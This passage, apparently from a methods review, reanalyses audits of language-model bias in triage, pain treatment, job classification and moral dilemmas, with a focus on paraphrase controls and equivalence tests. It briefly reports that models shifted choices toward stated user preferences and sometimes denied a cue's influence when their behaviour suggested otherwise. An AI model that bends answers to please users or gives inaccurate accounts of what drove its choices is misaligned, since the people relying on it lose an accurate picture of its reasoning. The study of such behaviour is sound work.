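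Some results hint at a demographic effect. On the 70B model, seven of the 14 profiles had at least one p-value below 0.05. With five tests per profile, chance would produce at most 3.5 such profiles on average. All six race and gender profiles also shifted answers towards "yes" on both models. Neither pattern is conclusive, because every profile is compared with the same reference, the white man. If some incidental feature of the phrase describing him made "yes" less likely, all six would appear favoured. The reference can't explain the gap of 0.78 between ages 20 and 100 on the 70B model, since it drops out of that comparison. But age can be a legitimate reason for a different answer in some scenarios, such as one about an organ transplant.

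The original claim about Claude 2.0 also has support that the Llama results do not weaken. Tamkin and colleagues rewrote the scenarios in six styles, including a bulleted list, an emotional plea and a sloppy message full of typos. The size of the effects varied, but their direction stayed largely the same. When they replaced the words for race and gender with names typical of each group, the favourable effects became much smaller but remained significant for every group except Black people. Brittleness alone could explain these results only if it pushed the answers the same way in all these wordings, which seems unlikely. Yang and colleagues say that their results on other models do not contradict the original.

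### Triage advice and "colorful" patients

The second audit compared models with people. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, changed the patient's gender or style of speech in 100 medical cases and asked whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic or needed resources such as lab tests. Four models and 36 medical students answered. To measure stability, the researchers used the mutual information between the answers before and after an edit:

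**MI = Σ P(a, b) log[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]**

Here, a is the answer to the original case, b is the answer to the edited one, and the sum runs over the four combinations of "yes" and "no". MI is higher when the first answer better predicts the second. MI was higher for the students than for the models on nearly all comparisons, so Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and style influence models more than they influence clinicians.

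But MI also depends on how often the answer is "yes". A model that answers "yes" in 10% of cases and never changes an answer has an MI of 0.33, using natural logarithms. People who answer "yes" in half the cases and change 10% of their answers, equally in both directions, have an MI of 0.37, so they would seem more stable than the model that changed nothing. This matters here because the students recommended managing at home far more often than the models did. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" to that question in 10% of the unedited cases when Yang and colleagues ran it. Some of the models' apparent sensitivity may therefore come from their lopsided answers.

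Yang and colleagues compared each edit's effect on a model with the effect of a matched paraphrase on the same model. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests, of which five were significant after a Bonferroni correction within each set of 12. Chance alone would produce at most 0.6 significant results on average, including the effect of rounding the threshold, so the five are unlikely to be flukes. All five involve the "colorful" style on Llama 3.1 8B. Because the measures overlap, they amount to two findings, one about managing at home and one about visiting a clinic. For managing at home, the colorful style flipped 17 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did.

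Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects larger than sampling noise. Only these two also had effects larger than those of the paraphrases, and only by a generous count that requires just one significant measure out of five. The other 12 include all six combinations with uncertain language.

The two surviving findings have another possible explanation besides the undersized paraphrases. MedPerturb used Llama 3 8B to write the colorful versions, whereas GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases. The only model that reacted more strongly to the colorful versions than to the paraphrases was Llama 3.1 8B, which may have responded partly to the style of text from its own model family. Using paraphrases written by Llama would test this.

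The flip rates for swapping or removing gender did not differ significantly from those for paraphrasing or for adding a sentence about a family member. On managing at home, the gender swap and its paraphrase had the same flip rate on both models. These results make a large gender effect unlikely, but 100 cases can't rule out a modest one. If each edit flipped 5% of answers independently, the difference between their flip rates would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and it would have to reach about 8 points to pass the corrected significance threshold.

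The original comparison with clinicians could still be right, since a model that reacts to any rewording would also react more than clinicians do to a change of gender. Nobody showed the students the paraphrases, so it is unclear how stable their answers would have been. But the control undermines the explanation that the models were relying on gender, which Gourabathina and colleagues offered as a possibility alongside brittleness.

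### Pain treatment

Logé, Dadey and colleagues (*Q-Pain*, 2021) wrote 50 descriptions of patients for whom pain medication was appropriate. They filled in four races, two genders and typical first names, then measured the probability that a model would refuse the medication. After a Bonferroni correction, seven of the 28 pairs of race-gender groups differed significantly for GPT-2 and twelve for GPT-3.

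Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Large but not with GPT-3. This time five pairs differed significantly, and in three of them the refusal rate was higher for Asian men. The largest gap, between Asian and Hispanic men, was 2.9 percentage points. Yang and colleagues doubt that race was the cause, because paraphrasing one group's descriptions also had a significant effect for four of the five pairs.

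However, the paraphrase had a significant effect in 18 of the 28 pairs. Five pairs picked at random would include about three with a significant paraphrase effect on average, and four or more 40% of the time. The overlap therefore adds no evidence about race in those five pairs. The 18 significant results do show that GPT-2 is extremely brittle, and that paraphrasing shifts its outputs more in one direction than the other, since these tests would have missed shifts that cancelled out.

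Showing that the racial effect was spurious would require testing the difference between the two effects, and a second experiment comes closer to doing that. Yang and colleagues changed white male patients to Black or Asian ones and compared the resulting log-odds of treatment with the log-odds after a control edit. They used two controls: a matched paraphrase of the white patient's description and the fixed sentence "This patient record has been reviewed." The table gives the results for GPT-2. A positive number means that treatment was more likely after the demographic change than after the control edit. The last row is the first row minus the second.

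| Patient | Compared with paraphrase | Compared with fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.117 | +0.034 |
| Asian | −0.004 | −0.087 |
| Difference between Black and Asian | 0.121 | 0.121 |

The researchers tested only for shifts against non-white patients. They found one for Asian patients compared with the fixed sentence (p < 0.001), but not compared with the paraphrase (p = 0.427). For Black patients compared with the paraphrase, the one-sided p-value was 0.999, which corresponds to about 0.002 in a two-sided test. So GPT-2 seems to disfavour Asian patients when the control is the fixed sentence, and to favour Black patients when it is the paraphrase.

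Using the paraphrases as the control instead of the fixed sentence moves both estimates by 0.083, because the paraphrases made treatment less likely. The gap between Black and Asian patients stays at 0.121, because the effect of editing cancels out when the two estimates are compared. In the 28-pair experiment, Black and Asian men also differed significantly, by 2.5 percentage points. The general effect of editing the text therefore doesn't explain why GPT-2's outputs differed between these two groups.

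GPT-2 and GPT-3 could still have reacted to the patients' names instead of to race. Logé and colleagues noticed that the models sometimes called the patient by the wrong name in their explanations, mostly when the patient had an Asian name. Unfamiliar names might also have changed the probability of refusal. An auditor could check this by giving patients of the same race more and less familiar names. Logé and colleagues also suggest replacing the racial descriptor with one unrelated to race, such as "green" or "short".

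Two newer models, Qwen3 8B and 32B, showed no significant shift against Black or Asian patients with either control. The 8B result is only weak evidence that there was no shift, because its p-values imply standard errors of about 0.3 to 0.4, so the test would probably have missed a shift of 0.5. Yang and colleagues also cite Poulain and colleagues (2024), who found no significant overall bias in eight newer models on the same descriptions.

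### Professors and nurses

If nearly every result were null, readers might suspect that the paraphrase control hides real effects, so Yang and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. They selected biographies of equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, 4,472 in the main set and another 1,724 in a smaller one. They swapped the gendered words in each biography and asked Qwen3 8B and 32B whether the person was a professor or a nurse. They predicted that changing a biography to female would make the models less likely to answer "professor", because many texts associate men with higher-status jobs.

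In the main set, changing the gender in a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 on the 8B model and 0.49 on the 32B model, and the p-values were so small that chance is very unlikely to explain either shift. Yet the gender swap flipped only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, or about 30 of the 4,472 biographies. The log-odds were usually so far from zero that a shift of about 0.5 did not change the answer. Their standard deviation was 15 to 20, and at log-odds of 15 the probability of the other answer is about one in three million.

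The choice of control hardly changed the estimate for the biographies. For the 32B model, the estimate was −0.485 with the paraphrase and −0.488 with a fixed sentence. This is mainly because half the biographies changed from male to female and half from female to male, so the control's own effect cancelled out. The Q-Pain experiment changed patients only from white to another race, so the control's effect stayed in the estimate.

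The result also shows that the method can detect a much subtler effect than the one in the earlier positive control, where models had to say whether a patient was male. It doesn't show that the models should ignore gender in this task. Most nurses are women, so gender is some evidence about a person's job, though acting on it can be unfair to the individual.

### Few cases and older models

The successful test had far more data than the others, and much of the difference in outcomes may come from that.

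| Dataset | Texts per comparison | Models in the original audit | Models with paraphrase control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | 70 | Claude 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| MedPerturb | 100 | GPT-4, Palmyra-Med 70B, two Llama models | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| Q-Pain | 50 | GPT-2 Large, GPT-3 | GPT-2 Large, Qwen3 8B and 32B |
| Bias in Bios | 4,472 | – | Qwen3 8B and 32B |

If the answers varied equally in all four datasets, the standard error would be eight times as large with 70 scenarios as with 4,472 biographies. The null results for DiscrimEval and MedPerturb include the two divergences, the most sensitive measures in the simulations. But their sensitivity to the size of an effect doesn't make up for ignoring its direction, and correcting for 12 or 14 tests makes small effects even harder to detect.

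The choice of models also limits these findings. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the re-analyses include no closed commercial model. The MedPerturb comparison is not exact, because the original audit's code lists Llama 3.3 70B, while Yang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B. One can't assume newer or larger models would show smaller demographic effects. The 70B model flipped fewer answers than the 8B model in several tests, but on DiscrimEval its average shifts for race were three to five times as large. A demographic effect of a given size is also easier to detect in a model that is steadier under paraphrasing, because the baseline is lower.

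Tamkin and colleagues worked at Anthropic and could read Claude 2.0's probabilities, but outside auditors of closed models usually have to rely on sampled answers. In the smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the gender effect on Qwen3 8B was no longer detectable in the flip rate (p = 0.093), although it was still unmistakable in the log-odds. An audit of a closed model may therefore need thousands of texts, or many repeats of each, to find an effect that would be detectable in the probabilities with much less data.

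### An audit without paraphrases

In their triage audit, Aljohani and colleagues checked whether models repeated their answers but did not include a paraphrase control. Their results still allow a useful comparison because they added several versions of the same kind of line to each case. The table gives the share of 352 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B assigned a different level of urgency after one line was added.

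| Added information | Any change | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15.9% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 19.0% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Stable housing | 18.8% | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 18.2% | 2.6% | 15.6% |

The line about a Black patient changed 19% of answers, and the line about a white patient changed nearly 16%. If the two sets of changes were independent, the gap of 3.1 points would be about one standard error. Both lines also made the model assign slightly less urgency overall. Most of these changes seem to come from adding any line about race.

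The two lines about housing also changed almost the same share of answers, so a test that only counted changed answers would find no difference between them. But stable housing nearly always lowered the urgency, while homelessness mostly raised it. The net shifts differ by about 31 percentage points, roughly ten times the standard error if the two shifts are independent. The model evidently responded to what the lines said about the patient, not just to the extra text. However, Aljohani and colleagues used only one phrase for each condition, so other descriptions of a patient's housing might have had a weaker effect.

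## Which cue effects in moral dilemmas exceed the baseline?

Several published cue effects in moral dilemmas are far too large to be sampling noise, and some also exceed the effect of an edit without the cue. But the control edits in these studies rarely match the cue edits closely, and some of the cues give a model a legitimate reason to change its answer. Blandfort and colleagues added short appeals for one of two options, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold Reddit posts or added a remark by the narrator. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw and colleagues put emotional passages in front of dilemmas.

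| Cue | Control | Shift with cue | Shift with control | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal for one option | Same prompt, run again | 12.3–17.7 points | 1.1–2.5 points | A rerun does not measure brittleness |
| Appeal to save one group | Irrelevant sentence about the group | 1.1 in log-odds | 0.6 in log-odds | Some irrelevant sentences also favour the group |
| Post retold in another form | Small edits | 24.3% of verdicts flipped | 7.5% flipped | The instructions and verdict labels changed too |
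| Narrator's remark about blame | Small edits | 10.8% flipped | 7.5% flipped | The remark may be moral evidence |
| Unpleasant passage before the dilemma | Neutral passage | Up to 30 points or more | Roughly 20 points or more | Only ten passages of each kind |

### Appeals for one option

In Blandfort and colleagues' main task, a model chooses between two outcomes such as "5 rich people are saved from death" and "4 poor people are saved from death". The groups differ in wealth, age, gender, handedness or nationality, and each has one to ten members. The researchers tested all combinations of group sizes in both orders and collected eight answers per comparison. They then added one of seven cues, each in two versions that favoured opposite groups.

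Five of the cues are single sentences in the user's message that state the user's preference, cite a survey, report a rumour, make an emotional appeal ("It would make me really happy if you favored [group A]") or say whom "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour. Another tells the model it belongs to one of the groups. The last is a set of three worked examples in which the smaller group is always saved. The same kinds of cue appeared in BBQ, the set of questions about social stereotypes, and in DailyDilemmas, where they named a value such as courage instead of a group.

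On average, a cue shifted choices by 15.0 percentage points in the triage task, 17.7 in BBQ and 12.3 in DailyDilemmas. In one extreme result, DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning chose the older person in 47% of its answers to flattering questions such as "Who acted responsibly?" when there was no cue. Adding one sentence about whom a helpful assistant would favour changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on the group the sentence named.

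To measure sampling noise, Blandfort and colleagues ran the baseline prompts again. The average drift was 1.1 points in the triage task, 1.7 in BBQ and 2.5 in DailyDilemmas. No baseline in triage or BBQ drifted by more than 5.2 points. To save money, they reran only the models without reasoning in those two tasks, so the noise for the reasoning versions there is unknown. Even so, noise can explain very little of the average shifts.

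To measure how far an extra sentence of any kind would move the answers, which a rerun doesn't show, Blandfort and colleagues wrote irrelevant sentences with grammar similar to the cues. For example, they replaced the survey about whom to save with a survey showing that one group "listen to more jazz music" than the other. They tested three models on the triage task with four of the cues and three of the group pairs. The table averages the published shifts in log-odds over the four cues, ignoring direction.

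| Model | Appeal for a group | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to think step by step | 0.5 | 0.1 |

In most rows, the appeal moved choices at least about twice as much as the irrelevant sentence did, so these models responded to the appeal's content. Llama 3.3 70B without step-by-step thinking is the exception, since the sentence about jazz shifted its log-odds by 2.9 and the survey about whom to save shifted them by only 1.6. An auditor who compared this model's cue effects only with a rerun of the baseline would have attributed the shifts to the appeals, when almost any sentence about the groups could produce them.

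The control probably sets the baseline too high in places. One of its irrelevant sentences is "I personally would prefer [group] to go first in a board game", which still suggests that the user likes the group. If a model responds to that suggestion, it is responding to a weaker form of the cue, so subtracting its response understates the cue's effect.

Blandfort and colleagues added nonsense, which contains no such hint, to the triage prompts of three reasoning models. They used either random characters or a false sum ("2 * 3 + 4/2 = 111"). None of the 18 tests on DeepSeek found a significant shift, but three did on GPT-5.2 and eight on Llama. The false sum reduced GPT-5.2's preference for saving the poor by about 11%, while the real cues shifted this model's choices by 7 points on average. With the false sum, GPT-5.2 also chose the larger group in about 93% of cases instead of 80%, perhaps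 because a line of arithmetic draws attention to the number of lives. All three of GPT-5.2's significant shifts were in choices between rich and poor people, so a cue about wealth has to exceed a higher baseline than a cue about age or gender.

### Eleven ways to state a preference

Blandfort and colleagues also reworded one cue, the user's stated preference for saving the young or the old. The ten new versions included capitals, typing errors, filler words and the passive voice. The table shows how often each model chose to save the young, with the range over all eleven wordings.

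| Model | No cue | User prefers the young | User prefers the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77% | 97–98% | 35–55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 100% | 0–29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 79–94% | 63–78% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 90% | 93–98% | 73–94% |

The cue shifted DeepSeek's and Llama's choices in the intended direction in every wording, although the size of the effect varied. When the user preferred the old, Llama saved the young in 27% of cases with the original wording and in 0.1% with the sentence in the passive voice. Testing a single wording would have shown the right direction but given a poor estimate of the effect's size.

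Grok's response to a preference for the old is less certain. The share of young people it saved fell below the baseline in six wordings and rose above it in five. Some of these differences are within sampling noise, but the passive voice lowered the share by 17 points and an exclamation mark raised it by 4. Blandfort and colleagues conclude that the directions of the effects are mostly stable, which is true of the other three models. They tested different wordings only for this cue and the choice between young and old, so the other cues could be more sensitive to wording.

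### When a cue backfires

In all eleven wordings, GPT-5.2 saved the young more often when the user preferred the old. Blandfort and colleagues call this a backfire, meaning that the choice moves away from the option the cue favours. GPT-5.2 also saved the young more often when the user preferred the young, and this effect was larger, so its response was asymmetric.

In the original wording, a preference for the young raised the share by 32.4 points and a preference for the old raised it by 12.7. The directional effect is therefore 9.9 points, and the effect shared by both versions of the cue is 22.6 points. An auditor who tested only the preference for the young would report that GPT-5.2 shifts 32 points toward its users' preference, even though more than a third of that shift also occurs when the user states the opposite preference.

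In the triage task, 17.7% of the significant effects were backfires (shifts in the wrong direction), compared with 10.5% in BBQ and 0.2% in DailyDilemmas. Chance can't explain most of the triage backfires. Blandfort and colleagues found 84 across 700 combinations of model, pair of groups, cue and direction. If no cue had any effect, a test at the 5% level would produce about 17.

Backfire rates varied widely by model and cue. Without reasoning, 75% of GPT-5.2's significant triage effects went in the wrong direction, compared with 3% of DeepSeek's. Across all models, rumours backfired in 37.5% of significant cases and worked examples in 9%. When a model already favoured one group, cues for the other group backfired in 26% of significant cases, twice the rate for cues that supported its preference. Adding a sentence to the prompt to correct a model's bias therefore has a fair chance of making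 the bias worse.

Many backfires may be reactions to the cue's content. In their written reasoning, models often rejected a cue as discriminatory and then chose the other group. This can be a sensible response. In a small pilot, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether to first process visa applications from people affiliated with a church or those from people affiliated with an Islamic centre. It chose the church group in 89% of cases without a cue, but in only 11% when the prompt added that the office had typically put the church group first. A history of favouring one religion is a reason to suspect discrimination, so the model may have been compensating for it.

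That explanation fits the other half of the pilot less well. When the prompt said that the office had typically put the Islamic group first, the church group's share rose to 98%. The model may have chosen against whichever precedent the prompt gave. The pilot had no irrelevant sentence for comparison, so it is unclear how much any remark about the office's past would have changed the result.

Blandfort and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, after each choice, whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them. In 78% of the answers from combinations with a significant backfire, the model identified the cue and denied that it had mattered. They treat these denials as inconsistent with the model's behaviour, but many could be correct. The preference for the old raised GPT-5.2's share of young people saved from 57% to 70%, which requires only 13 in every 100 choices to change.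 In the other 87, the model might have chosen the same group without the cue, which would make a denial accurate.

Reasoning reduced backfires in the triage task from 24–25% of significant effects to 7–9%. It also reduced the influence of emotional appeals and user preferences, but more than tripled the influence of the worked examples. Models seemed to treat the examples as evidence of the rule to apply. Part of this increase may instead come from the analysis dropping invalid answers, which could have left an unrepresentative set of choices. Qwen3 235B with reasoning gave no valid answer in 61% of cases when the examples favoured the rich and in 15% when they favoured the poor.

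### Requests and proxy cues

Nearly all of these cues indicate what the model should choose or whom others would choose, so they are closer to requests than to proxy cues. An assistant that saves the young because the user asked it to may be too compliant, but it isn't treating the user's wish as a feature of the dilemma. Dana's job doesn't indicate which verdict anyone wants. A model could ignore appeals and still judge her more harshly for selling cars, or follow every appeal and treat all jobs alike.

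The cue that assigns the model an identity comes closest to a proxy, because "You are a poor person" names no preferred outcome. This cue had one of the largest effects in the triage task, 19 points on average. With reasoning off and no cue, Grok saved men and women about equally often. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but when told that it was female, it saved women in 99% of cases.

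However, the identity replaced the standard instruction "You are a helpful assistant", so the edit removed one role and added another. Blandfort and colleagues did not test an irrelevant identity, such as "You are a person who likes jazz", which would show how much of the shift comes from losing the assistant's role. The identity may also work as an instruction to answer as a poor person would, in which case the model is again roughly following the prompt.

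### Retelling the same quarrel

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash retell each Reddit post in two ways. The third-person version replaced the narrator with "the main person" and used neutral language. The first-person version kept the narrator's voice but removed every reference to Reddit and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" The two versions flipped 24.3% of verdicts overall. Rates ranged from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen2.5 72B and were well above sampling noise for all four models. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same under all the small edits but flipped in a retelling.

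The paper attributes these flips to narrative perspective, but the first-person version barely changes the perspective because the original posts are already in the first person. In the published example, the only change is from "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" First-person versions still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for third-person versions. Most of the flips therefore occur without the switch to the third person.

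The retellings could change more of a post than the small edits could. The small edits could change or remove no more than about 10% of a post, or add one sentence of up to 20 tokens. In the retellings, Gemini had to keep the events the same but could change any number of words. On two of the three questions in Yang and colleagues' medical cases, the largest paraphrases flipped more than twice as many answers as the smallest. A similar effect of size could explain part of the gap between 7.5% and 24.3%.

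The instructions changed as well. For the original posts and the small edits, the prompt named the subreddit and asked for one of its verdicts, such as "YTA", with the forum's definitions. For the first-person retellings, it asked the model to "analyze the following ethical dilemma" and offered labels such as "At_Fault". The third-person retellings used a third set of labels. Elsewhere in the same study, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that moving the same instructions to the system prompt flipped 22.5% of verdicts, though in a sample with more borderline cases. New instructions and labels could easily have a similar effect.

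The direction of the flips fits this explanation too. Both versions moved verdicts away from blaming one side and towards blaming everyone or no one. The forum's name and central question encourage a verdict on one person, and the retellings removed both. A neutral narrator could also make a quarrel sound more balanced, so the direction alone doesn't confirm this explanation.

Separating these explanations would take two more conditions: the original post with the new instructions, and the retold post with the old ones. Without them, the 24.3% is evidence that verdicts depend on how someone presents a quarrel and asks about it, but not an estimate of the effect of point of view.

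### Remarks about who is to blame

The effects of the persuasion cues are much closer in size to those of the small edits. Gemini usually added one sentence in which the narrator took a position on the quarrel, and the instructions and labels stayed the same. The examples below come from the paper and are shown with the share of verdicts that each type of cue flipped.

| Remark | Intended effect | Verdicts flipped |
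|---|---|---|
| "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | More blame | 12.1% |
| "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | More blame | 11.6% |
| "I feel like I messed up here" | More blame | 10.5% |
| "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | Less blame | 11.0% |
| "They've done this kind of thing before" | Less blame | 10.6% |
| "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | Less blame | 9.1% |

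The best comparison among the small edits is the added irrelevant sentence about the weather, which flipped 8.1% of verdicts. The remarks flipped 1 to 4 percentage points more. For some remarks, the flip rate alone would hardly justify a claim about the cue.

The direction of the flips is stronger evidence. Adding a statement that most people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points. With 2,939 posts, the standard error is at most about 0.6 points, even if the four models' verdicts on a post count as one observation. Subtracting the published counts for the other edits from the total shows that small edits produced a net shift of less than 1 point in the opposite direction, towards clearing the narrator.

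The sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here" backfired, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, about three standard errors. In one post, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. When his closing question about whether he was in the wrong was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

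Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-defence as a sign of low credibility. But the edit that added self-defence often removed something too, because Gemini had to delete or replace any statement that contradicted the new one. In one published example, it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Remorse is a common reason to judge someone more mildly, so deleting it could by itself have raised the blame. An auditor could test this by deleting only the remorse in one version and adding only the self-defence in another.

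Most of these remarks are also moral evidence, as the paper acknowledges. If Dana says she has let her brother down like this before, the lie about the plumber becomes part of a pattern, and many people would judge her more harshly. If all her friends think she was wrong, they may know details she left out. A model that adjusts its verdict in these cases may be reasoning well. A larger effect than the small edits produce shows that the model responded to the remark, but not that it should have ignored the remark.

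Researchers could learn more by varying the quality of the evidence. Dana might report the opinion of friends who know the whole story, or of strangers who have heard one sentence about it. If the model treats the opinions as evidence, the friends' opinion should change its verdict more. If both versions changed its verdict equally, the model would be reacting to the mention of other people's approval, which is much closer to a proxy cue.

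### Unpleasant passages before a dilemma

Shaw and colleagues chose emotional passages that have no bearing on the dilemma. They used 30 short texts and 30 images, with ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant of each. The texts come from a psychological database and describe everyday experiences such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from ordinary duties. They also rewrote the texts so that the events happened to "you".

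The neutral passages serve as controls, and they change the meaning of the headline result. One of the three benchmarks, MoralChoice, offers two actions in a short scenario, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The measure is the probability of the action that follows a moral rule, relative to the action that breaks it:

**moral action probability = p(follows the rule) / [p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule)]**

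When one action was clearly right, unpleasant passages lowered this probability by more than 30 points for Llama 3.2 3B compared with no passage. Compared with neutral passages, they lowered it by at most a little over 10 points for any model. Neutral passages must therefore have lowered Llama's figure by roughly 20 points or more, so at least about two thirds of its drop came from adding any passage before the scenario.

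The length of the texts may explain much of that. They average 941 characters and come before a scenario with one sentence of context, which could easily confuse a three-billion-parameter model. A model that usually picks the right action in clear-cut cases also has more room to get worse than to improve, so confusion alone would lower its average. Pleasant passages lowered Llama's figure too.

Other effects shrink less when the comparison is with neutral passages instead of no passage. On Norm Bank, a benchmark of judgments about whether everyday actions are wrong, unpleasant passages raised the probability that Qwen3 4B would answer "It's wrong" by over 20 points compared with no passage and by over 15 compared with neutral ones. On 250 Reddit posts, they raised the share of Gemma 3 4B's verdicts that blamed everyone by 7.1 points compared with no passage and by 4.5 compared with neutral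 ones. The study tested the images only on MoralChoice, where their effects were similar to those of the texts but weaker.

Pleasant passages generally moved judgments the opposite way, making the models more likely to choose the moral action and to approve of other people's behaviour. The length of the added text can't explain shifts in opposite directions, so the smaller models seem to respond to emotional tone. These passages are the best example here of a morally irrelevant cue whose effect exceeds that of its control.

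The effect is less certain to hold for other passages. The statistical analysis treats the scenarios as a sample from a larger set but doesn't do the same for the passages. There are only ten unpleasant and ten neutral passages, and testing them on hundreds of scenarios can't average out their peculiarities. The unpleasant passages may also differ from the neutral ones in length, intensity or subject. A simple check would be to average each passage's effect over all the scenarios and then compare the ten unpleasant averages with the ten neutral ones.

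GPT-4.1 was the only large model in the study. On Norm Bank and the Reddit posts, neither pleasant nor unpleasant passages shifted its judgments significantly in the expected direction. On MoralChoice, however, it was least likely to choose the moral action after an unpleasant passage. Large models may be less sensitive to emotional tone, but one model from 2025 is too little evidence to be confident.

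## What does it mean when a cue does not exceed the baseline?

Suppose an auditor replaces "a car salesperson" with "a nurse" in 200 dilemmas like Dana's and finds an excess effect of 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 2.9 points. The 95% interval runs from −4.7 to 6.7 points, so the effect isn't significant. The job may have no effect of its own. The audit may also have been too small, since with this standard error the true effect must be at least about 8 points for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Or the model's verdicts may change so often after any edit that they hide the effect of the job.

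A p-value above 0.05 is consistent with all three explanations. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) write in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that interpreting such a value as "no effect" is one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. Yang and colleagues avoid this error in their limitations section. They interpret their null results as a failure to distinguish the cue from a paraphrase, not necessarily as the absence of an effect.

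### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

An equivalence test can show that an effect is smaller than a chosen margin, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. The auditor chooses the largest shift that would not matter, for example 3 points in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a true effect of +3 points or more and one of −3 points or less. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the auditor can treat the effect as negligible. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

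*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives an example of an irrelevant cue in human moral judgment. In one experiment, people made much harsher moral judgments after exposure to organic food. In a replication with 184 people, the two groups' averages differed by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. The margin was 0.384 points, based on how small an effect the original experiment could have detected. Both one-sided tests were significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.004), so the replication ruled out an effect as large as the margin.

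The audit of Dana's job can't establish equivalence because its 90% interval, 1 ± 1.645 × 2.9, or −3.8 to 5.8 points, extends past the margin at both ends. Lakens distinguishes four possible outcomes when researchers test for both a difference and equivalence. The table shows an invented example of each, with a margin of 3 points.

| Excess effect (standard error) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
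|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (1.0) | −1.5 to 2.5 | −1.1 to 2.1 | No effect detected, and any effect is negligible |
| 1.5 (0.6) | 0.3 to 2.7 | 0.5 to 2.5 | A real but negligible effect |
| 7.0 (2.9) | 1.3 to 12.7 | 2.2 to 11.8 | A real effect, not shown to be negligible |
| 1.0 (2.9) | −4.7 to 6.7 | −3.8 to 5.8 | Undetermined |

Even for the significant 7-point estimate, the true effect could be smaller than 3 points. The whole interval would have to lie above 3 points to show that the effect matters by the auditor's standard.

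For an estimate of 1 point to pass the equivalence test, the 90% interval can extend at most 2 points to each side. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of dilemmas, so with the unrounded standard error of 2.91 the auditor would need

**200 × (1.645 × 2.91 / 2)² ≈ 1,150 dilemmas**

This assumes that the larger audit also produces an estimate of 1 point. If the true effect is 1 point, the new estimate will be higher than that about half the time, and the test will fail. For an 80% chance of passing, the audit needs about 2,600 dilemmas if the true effect is 1 point, or about 1,600 if it is zero. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), which examines claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, uses a formula that would give only about 1,170 for a true effect of zero. With that many dilemmas, each one-sided test has an 80% chance of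 passing, but both have to pass, which happens only 60% of the time.

These numbers are large, but an equivalence test rightly places the burden of proof on anyone claiming that the cue has no meaningful effect beyond the baseline. If a non-significant result counts as a pass, a developer benefits from a small, noisy audit. An equivalence test gives the developer a reason to collect more data. It can still mislead if the edit barely conveys the cue, so the auditor also needs the positive controls described earlier.

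### Choosing the margin

Regulators have set a margin for generic drugs. According to Tomek and colleagues, the 90% interval for the ratio between the new drug and the reference drug must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Moral audits have no comparable convention, so auditors have to justify a margin by how a shift would affect the people being judged, and set it before they see the results.

*Relative Bias* (2025) instead bases its margin on how much a set of comparison models vary. The more those models differ, the more biased the audited model can be and still pass. Margins in standard deviations cause a similar problem. As Lakens points out, the same standardized margin allows a larger raw difference when the data vary more, so a noisy model would get a wider margin. A margin in percentage points would be the same for every model.

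If nobody fixed a margin in advance, an auditor can still report the smallest margin the data would have passed, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For Dana's job, that margin is 5.8 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds because they show which effects the data rule out, but not whether the remaining effects matter.

The published p-values for the MedQA gender swap imply a 90% interval for the excess flip rate of roughly −1.3 to 2.8 points for the 8B model and 0.1 to 2.7 points for the 70B model. Both intervals exclude an excess of 3 points, although only the 70B model's result was significant. But a small excess flip rate doesn't guarantee a small cue effect, especially in a noisy model.

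### Why a noisier model can pass

In Yang and colleagues' repeated-sampling test, swapping gender shifted two Llama models' responses by almost the same amount (0.0201 and 0.0192), but the shift was statistically significant only for the 70B model, whose responses were less noisy than the 8B model's. The p-values alone would therefore make the 8B model look less sensitive to gender.

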